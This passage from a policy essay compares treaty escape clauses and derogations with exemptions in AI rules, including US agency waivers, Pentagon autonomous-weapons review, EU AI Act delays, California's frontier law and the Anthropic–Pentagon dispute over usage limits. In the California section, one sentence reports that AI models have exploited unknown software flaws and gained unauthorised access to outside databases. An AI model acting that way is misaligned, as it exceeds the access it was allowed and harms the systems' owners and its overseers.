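Human rights treaties are a more direct test, because they let governments suspend some rights, but not others, in an emergency. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a government suspend rights only as far as the situation strictly requires, and the government must tell the Council of Europe what it has done and why.

Ukraine has used this clause, and the similar one in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, since 2015. After the full-scale invasion in 2022, it extended its derogations to cover martial law, which its parliament has mostly renewed 90 days at a time. It has remained a member of both treaties. During the same war, Ukraine used the legal way to relax its obligations under the human rights treaties, but invented a way to relax those under the landmine treaty, which provides none. This is some of the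 best evidence that a derogation clause can keep a party within the rules. But the comparison isn't perfect, because lifting a curfew is far easier than clearing a minefield.

Turkey also stayed in the treaty while judges reviewed its derogation. After the attempted coup of July 2016, it declared a three-month state of emergency and extended it seven times. In March 2018, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that there had been an emergency but ruled that the detention of two journalists had not been strictly necessary. Turkey let the emergency lapse that July. The review narrowed what the derogation could justify, but it came after the journalists had spent well over a year in detention, and it did not stop the renewals.

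Greece's military government left the European Convention on Human Rights. Army officers seized power in April 1967 and derogated from the convention. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case against them. In November 1969, the commission that then examined such complaints concluded that there had been no emergency threatening the life of the nation, and that the police had tortured prisoners. Greece announced its withdrawal the next month. It rejoined in 1974, after the dictatorship fell.

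A strict exemption may therefore drive out a member whose claim is refused. In the Greek case, this was probably better than the commission accepting the emergency to keep Greece in, because every later government could have cited that decision. The case also involved torture, which is banned absolutely, so even a very generous derogation clause would not have saved Greece's position.

### What the statistics can show

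Cases like these are memorable, but there are few of them. Political scientists have looked for broader patterns, and the three main studies examine treaties at different stages.

In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Barbara Koremenos studied how governments design treaties, using a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the UN's treaty collection. For each one, she recorded the problem the governments faced and the clauses they chose, then tested statistically whether the two were related. Escape clauses were more common where governments were very uncertain about future conditions. This suggests that drafters put flexibility where they expect to need it.

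Her study does not show that escape clauses work. Treaties that are likely to face shocks include these clauses more often, so treaties with them might have more breaches and departures than treaties without them, even if every clause helped.

In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008), Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt studied which countries join the world trade system. They focused on antidumping duties, which are extra tariffs that a government may put on imports sold at unfairly low prices if they harm its own producers. World trade rules permit these duties, but a government needs a domestic antidumping law to use them, so the researchers could compare countries that could use this escape clause with countries that could not.

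Kucik and Reinhardt found that countries with a working antidumping system were more likely to join the World Trade Organization, promised tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice. A government might pass an antidumping law because it already plans to join, so they estimated the two decisions together, allowing each to influence the other, and the results held.

Of the three studies, this one gives the strongest evidence about cause, but it depends on the statistical model separating a government's wish for an escape clause from its general wish to trade, which nobody can observe directly. It also measures whether governments join and how deeply they commit, not whether they leave. And a badly judged exemption from a safety rule could do permanent damage, whereas a mistaken antidumping duty makes some imports more expensive for a few years.

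In *Emergency and Escape* (2011), Emilie Hafner-Burton, Laurence Helfer and Christopher Fariss used worldwide data on states of emergency and derogations from 1976 to 2007 to estimate which kinds of government were more likely to derogate from human rights treaties. Stable democracies, where voters can remove leaders or courts can check them, were the most likely. The researchers think leaders in these countries derogate to gain time and to assure voters and judges that the restrictions are lawful and temporary. Some governments derogated repeatedly.

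The finding suggests that formal derogations depend on pressure at home. A dictatorship that fears neither courts nor elections can violate the treaty without filing anything, so a low number of derogations is not necessarily a good sign. The study can't show whether the derogation clause prevented withdrawals, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no withdrawal clause. When North Korea tried to leave it in 1997, the UN Secretary-General replied that it could do so only if every other member agreed.

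All research on this question has to account for governments choosing which treaties to join. Suppose 60 of 100 governments would keep to any treaty, while the other 40 expect a crisis and will join only a treaty with an escape clause. Even with the clause, 4 of those 40 eventually leave.

| | Strict treaty | Treaty with an escape clause |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 60 | 100 |
| Leave later | 0 | 4 |
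| Share of members that leave | 0% | 4% |
| Still members | 60 | 96 |

In this example the escape clause added 36 lasting members, but anyone who compared only the departure rates would conclude that such clauses drive members out. The example can also make the clause look better than it is, because it shows only how many members there are, not what they do. If all 100 governments used the clause whenever the treaty became inconvenient, the 60 in the strict treaty might provide more safety.

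The landmine treaty's drafters made roughly that trade in 1997, when they accepted the loss of the United States to get a complete ban. The trade would be harder to accept for an AI treaty, because most countries have no frontier developer. If the two or three countries with the most advanced developers stayed out, a strict treaty could have 160 members and still leave most of the dangerous models unregulated.

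## How exemptions in AI rules have worked so far

Officials and companies have been using some of the exemptions in AI rules for only a year or two, so the record is shorter than the landmine treaty's. The best figures come from US federal agencies, which must publish lists of how they use AI.

### Waivers in US federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the rules for how agencies use AI. It issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* in 2024. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) replaced it but kept many of the same safeguards.

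The requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its effects, have the assessment reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system, and monitor the system afterwards. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

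A waiver works like this:

1. The agency's chief AI officer assesses the risks of the particular system in its particular setting.
2. The officer finds in writing that a safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would be an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations.
3. Within 30 days, the officer sends OMB the waiver's scope, reasons and evidence.
4. The agency publishes a summary. An agency with no waivers has to say so publicly.
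5. Every year the officer certifies that the waiver is still valid, and can revoke it at any time.

Like the 90-day order in the first section, this waiver requires written reasons for one named system. But the officer who grants it works for the agency that wants it, and OMB is told only afterwards. The officer also doesn't have to consider whether a smaller departure from the rules would be enough.

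The memorandum also has blanket exemptions. It doesn't cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow its safeguards for high-impact AI. Small, short pilot projects are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

Agencies seem to have used the waiver very little. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, about twice as many as in 2024. Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an independent reconstruction of the official data. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the Energy Department as one of the only agencies with a waiver in use. The department waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it also classed the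 tool as not high-impact, so it apparently didn't need the waiver.

Agencies more often received extensions or decided that a use was not high-impact. In 2024, OMB gave agencies an extra year to bring 206 AI uses into compliance, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. In the 2025 lists, agencies decided that 110 uses were not high-impact, although they fell into categories that OMB presumes are.

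| Way to avoid a safeguard | Who decides | What they must show | Uses reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Agency's chief AI officer | The safeguard would add risk or block critical work | One named |
| One-year extension (2024) | OMB | A justification and efforts to comply | 206 |
| Finding that a use is not high-impact | Agency official | The use does not meet the definition | 110 |

Some reclassifications look reasonable. For example, the Energy Department took two Microsoft office assistants off its high-impact list, and such tools probably aren't used to decide much about anyone's rights. But reclassifying a system exempts it from every safeguard, and an agency needs less evidence to do that than to waive a single safeguard.

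Homeland Security, Justice and three other departments missed the deadline and had posted no updated lists when FedScoop checked. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match them against a database. The low number of waivers is therefore weak evidence that agencies follow the rules, just as a dictatorship may violate human rights without ever filing a derogation.

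The safeguards changed some behaviour. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on compliance for 90 high-impact AI uses and retired or pulled back four others. The Labor Department said it had paused or dropped every use that did not comply.

### The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons

The military has separate rules for autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit weapons that find and attack targets without a human operator. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) requires a panel of senior officials to approve some of these weapons. The policy also calls for human judgment over the use of force, but a person can satisfy this by deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

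Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the deputy defence secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told the same outlet that no weapon had been required to go through the review, which had existed since 2012. Outsiders could not tell whether no weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review each time. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that an official later refused to comment on individual systems.

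Congress has since required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive and the deployment of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The defence act for 2026 added waivers to what must be reported. The Pentagon must tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, giving the reasons, the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

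Congress can't refuse a waiver under this procedure, just as the whaling commission's scientists couldn't refuse a Japanese permit. But members will at least be able to count the waivers, and there may soon be more of them. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new command for such weapons, which the Pentagon wants running by October 2027.

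### Europe postpones the duties

In 2026, EU lawmakers weakened a rule by delaying it, which did not require widening its exemptions. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. It postponed those duties from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it postponed the duties from August 2027 to August 2028.

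The delay is a temporary blanket exemption for every company, whether or not it needs the time. The European Commission had a fair reason to propose a delay, since the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Its original proposal would have started the duties once the standards were available, or on the new dates at the latest. Lawmakers preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but give nobody a reason to finish the standards early.

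The postponement may also have a permanent effect. The Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so a later start exempts more systems. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter more for frontier AI, had already begun in August 2025, and the amendment did not postpone them.

### California's first year

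California had less to postpone because its frontier AI law mostly requires disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the strictest state bills on frontier models failed while more moderate ones became law. This supports the argument that some rules pass only because they leave a lot out.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, looks at the law a year after it passed. Much of the study concerns choices that will shape how the law works, such as which companies it should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Meanwhile, models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The study says California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

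Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group wants stricter federal rules, but its description of the law is accurate. Exemptions make compliance harder to verify, because developers can redact what they publish, and a stolen model counts as a reportable incident only after somebody has been hurt.

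Only three of the 13 companies that a Stanford group studied before the law took effect regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027, a state office must publish yearly summaries of the incidents reported to it, which will show whether reporting has improved. The law doesn't require a similar count of redactions, so there will be no official record of how often developers use that exemption.

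### Company promises that depend on rivals

The frameworks contain exemptions that developers wrote for themselves. OpenAI's 2025 framework says the company may lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

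This is a conditional exemption with sensible tests, but OpenAI decides whether it has passed them. The condition also depends on the least careful company in the market. Suppose five developers have safeguards rated 10 on some scale, and one drops to 2. If the other four have clauses like OpenAI's, each may drop to just above 2 and truthfully say it is still more careful than the company that lowered its safeguards first.

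Anthropic made a stricter promise in 2023, when its policy committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Later versions allowed weaker safeguards if a rival had already created the danger, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The usual argument for such a change is that if one careful developer pauses, less careful ones will take the lead. In November 2026 a statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision as evidence.

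In the escape-clause model, competition increased the disadvantages of keeping the promise until they outweighed those of abandoning it. The promise had lasted less than two and a half years. California now requires developers to follow their published frameworks, but a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. No official has to accept that justification.

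### Two fixed limits and "all lawful purposes"

In the same month, Anthropic refused to give up two other limits, its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The US military had used Claude models since 2024 on terms that included these bans but permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for anything lawful. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

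The Pentagon asked for a blanket exemption from Anthropic's rules that would cover "all lawful purposes" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The law sets few limits on autonomous weapons, since US policy permits them and lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the review. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that existing law was not written for AI's surveillance capabilities, and he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. His concern about reliability could have led to a conditional exemption, allowing use once a model passed agreed tests.

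On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the disputed limits on its use. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, and said he might instead use emergency production powers to compel it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

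Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. A California judge suspended one designation in March, as Anthropic (2026) notes in its brief for the other case. A federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces. The main rulings also went in opposite directions:

| Question | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
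|---|---|---|
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk under the statute? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Did the government punish it for its opinions? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did it get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, a later chance was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the hearing in Washington, Anthropic's lawyer argued that Hegseth had a legal duty to look for less intrusive measures, and that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude. The majority applied a very light necessity test. According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the ruling by the news site Bot Mutiny, the majority said Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay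 and expense of examining each use of Claude.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon, arguing that the military can't plan around a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of an essential tool. This argument is weakened by the California court's findings that the limits were only contractual and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the military used the model. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute targets deceptive sabotage, not openly stated contract terms. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could be used to coerce other suppliers.

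Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* on 20 November that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

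Even if Anthropic won its case completely, the Pentagon would not have to accept the company's two limits. The California judge who ruled for Anthropic also said the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, so it can buy from a developer that allows its AI to be used for "all lawful purposes".

### How far the older cases carry over

The reviewers of whaling and data retention worked slowly, but the practices they reviewed also changed slowly. A whale hunt in 2013 was much like one in 1990. If a developer releases a new model every four months, an exemption renewed once a year could cover three models before anyone reviews it again. This pace favours conditional exemptions that name one model, expire within months and set conditions a reviewer can check quickly, such as whether the model is running on a sealed network.

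Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for AI rules than it was for most of the older ones. Scientists can measure methyl bromide in the air, but they have no similar way to detect an unevaluated model inside an intelligence agency. This is a strong argument against a blanket exemption without reporting, but it favours a conditional exemption only if the reviewer has the security clearance and technical skill to examine the evidence. Where no such reviewer exists, Justice Jackson's warning about courts that merely take the army's word applies, and a blanket exemption with a confidential count of exempt models would at least avoid giving a false impression of review.

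Case-by-case review is practical because there are few frontier developers, so a regulator might get only ten or twenty applications a year. Each developer also accounts for so much of the risk that one unjustified exemption does more damage than it would in a large industry. Both points favour conditional exemptions over blanket ones. But a reviewer who deals with the same few companies every month may grow close to them, and the government may be reluctant to offend a company whose models it needs. Rotating the evaluators would help keep them from growing too close to the companies, though there may not be enough qualified people to do this.

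In most of the older cases, governments wanted exemptions for their own conduct or for an industry they supported. With frontier AI, a private company usually owns the model, and the state is both its customer and its regulator. A developer can refuse the state, as Anthropic did, but it risks losing far more than one contract. An absolute limit is therefore safer in a statute than in a company's terms of use, because a rival can't drop a statutory limit to win the contract. For evaluations, the overlap between civilian and military models favours a conditional exemption, because an agency that needs to hide how it uses a model rarely needs to hide the model itself, which the developer may also be selling to the public.

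Some AI harms would also be permanent before any court could rule. Suppose an unevaluated model has a 1% chance each month of causing irreversible damage. British campaigners needed 33 months to win their first ruling against the immigration exemption, by which time the chance would reach 28%. The Washington court took about seven months to rule on Anthropic's designation, which gives about 7%. A reviewer who refuses consent before the model is first used avoids the risk.

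This is a reason to require prior consent wherever a mistake is hard to reverse, and to allow no exemptions for a few acts, such as publishing the parameters of a model that evaluators have found extremely dangerous. However, delay can also do permanent harm. If an intelligence agency needs a model to find a flaw in the power grid before an attacker does, a six-week wait could be worse than the risk of using the model unevaluated, so the reviewer would have to be able to decide the same day.
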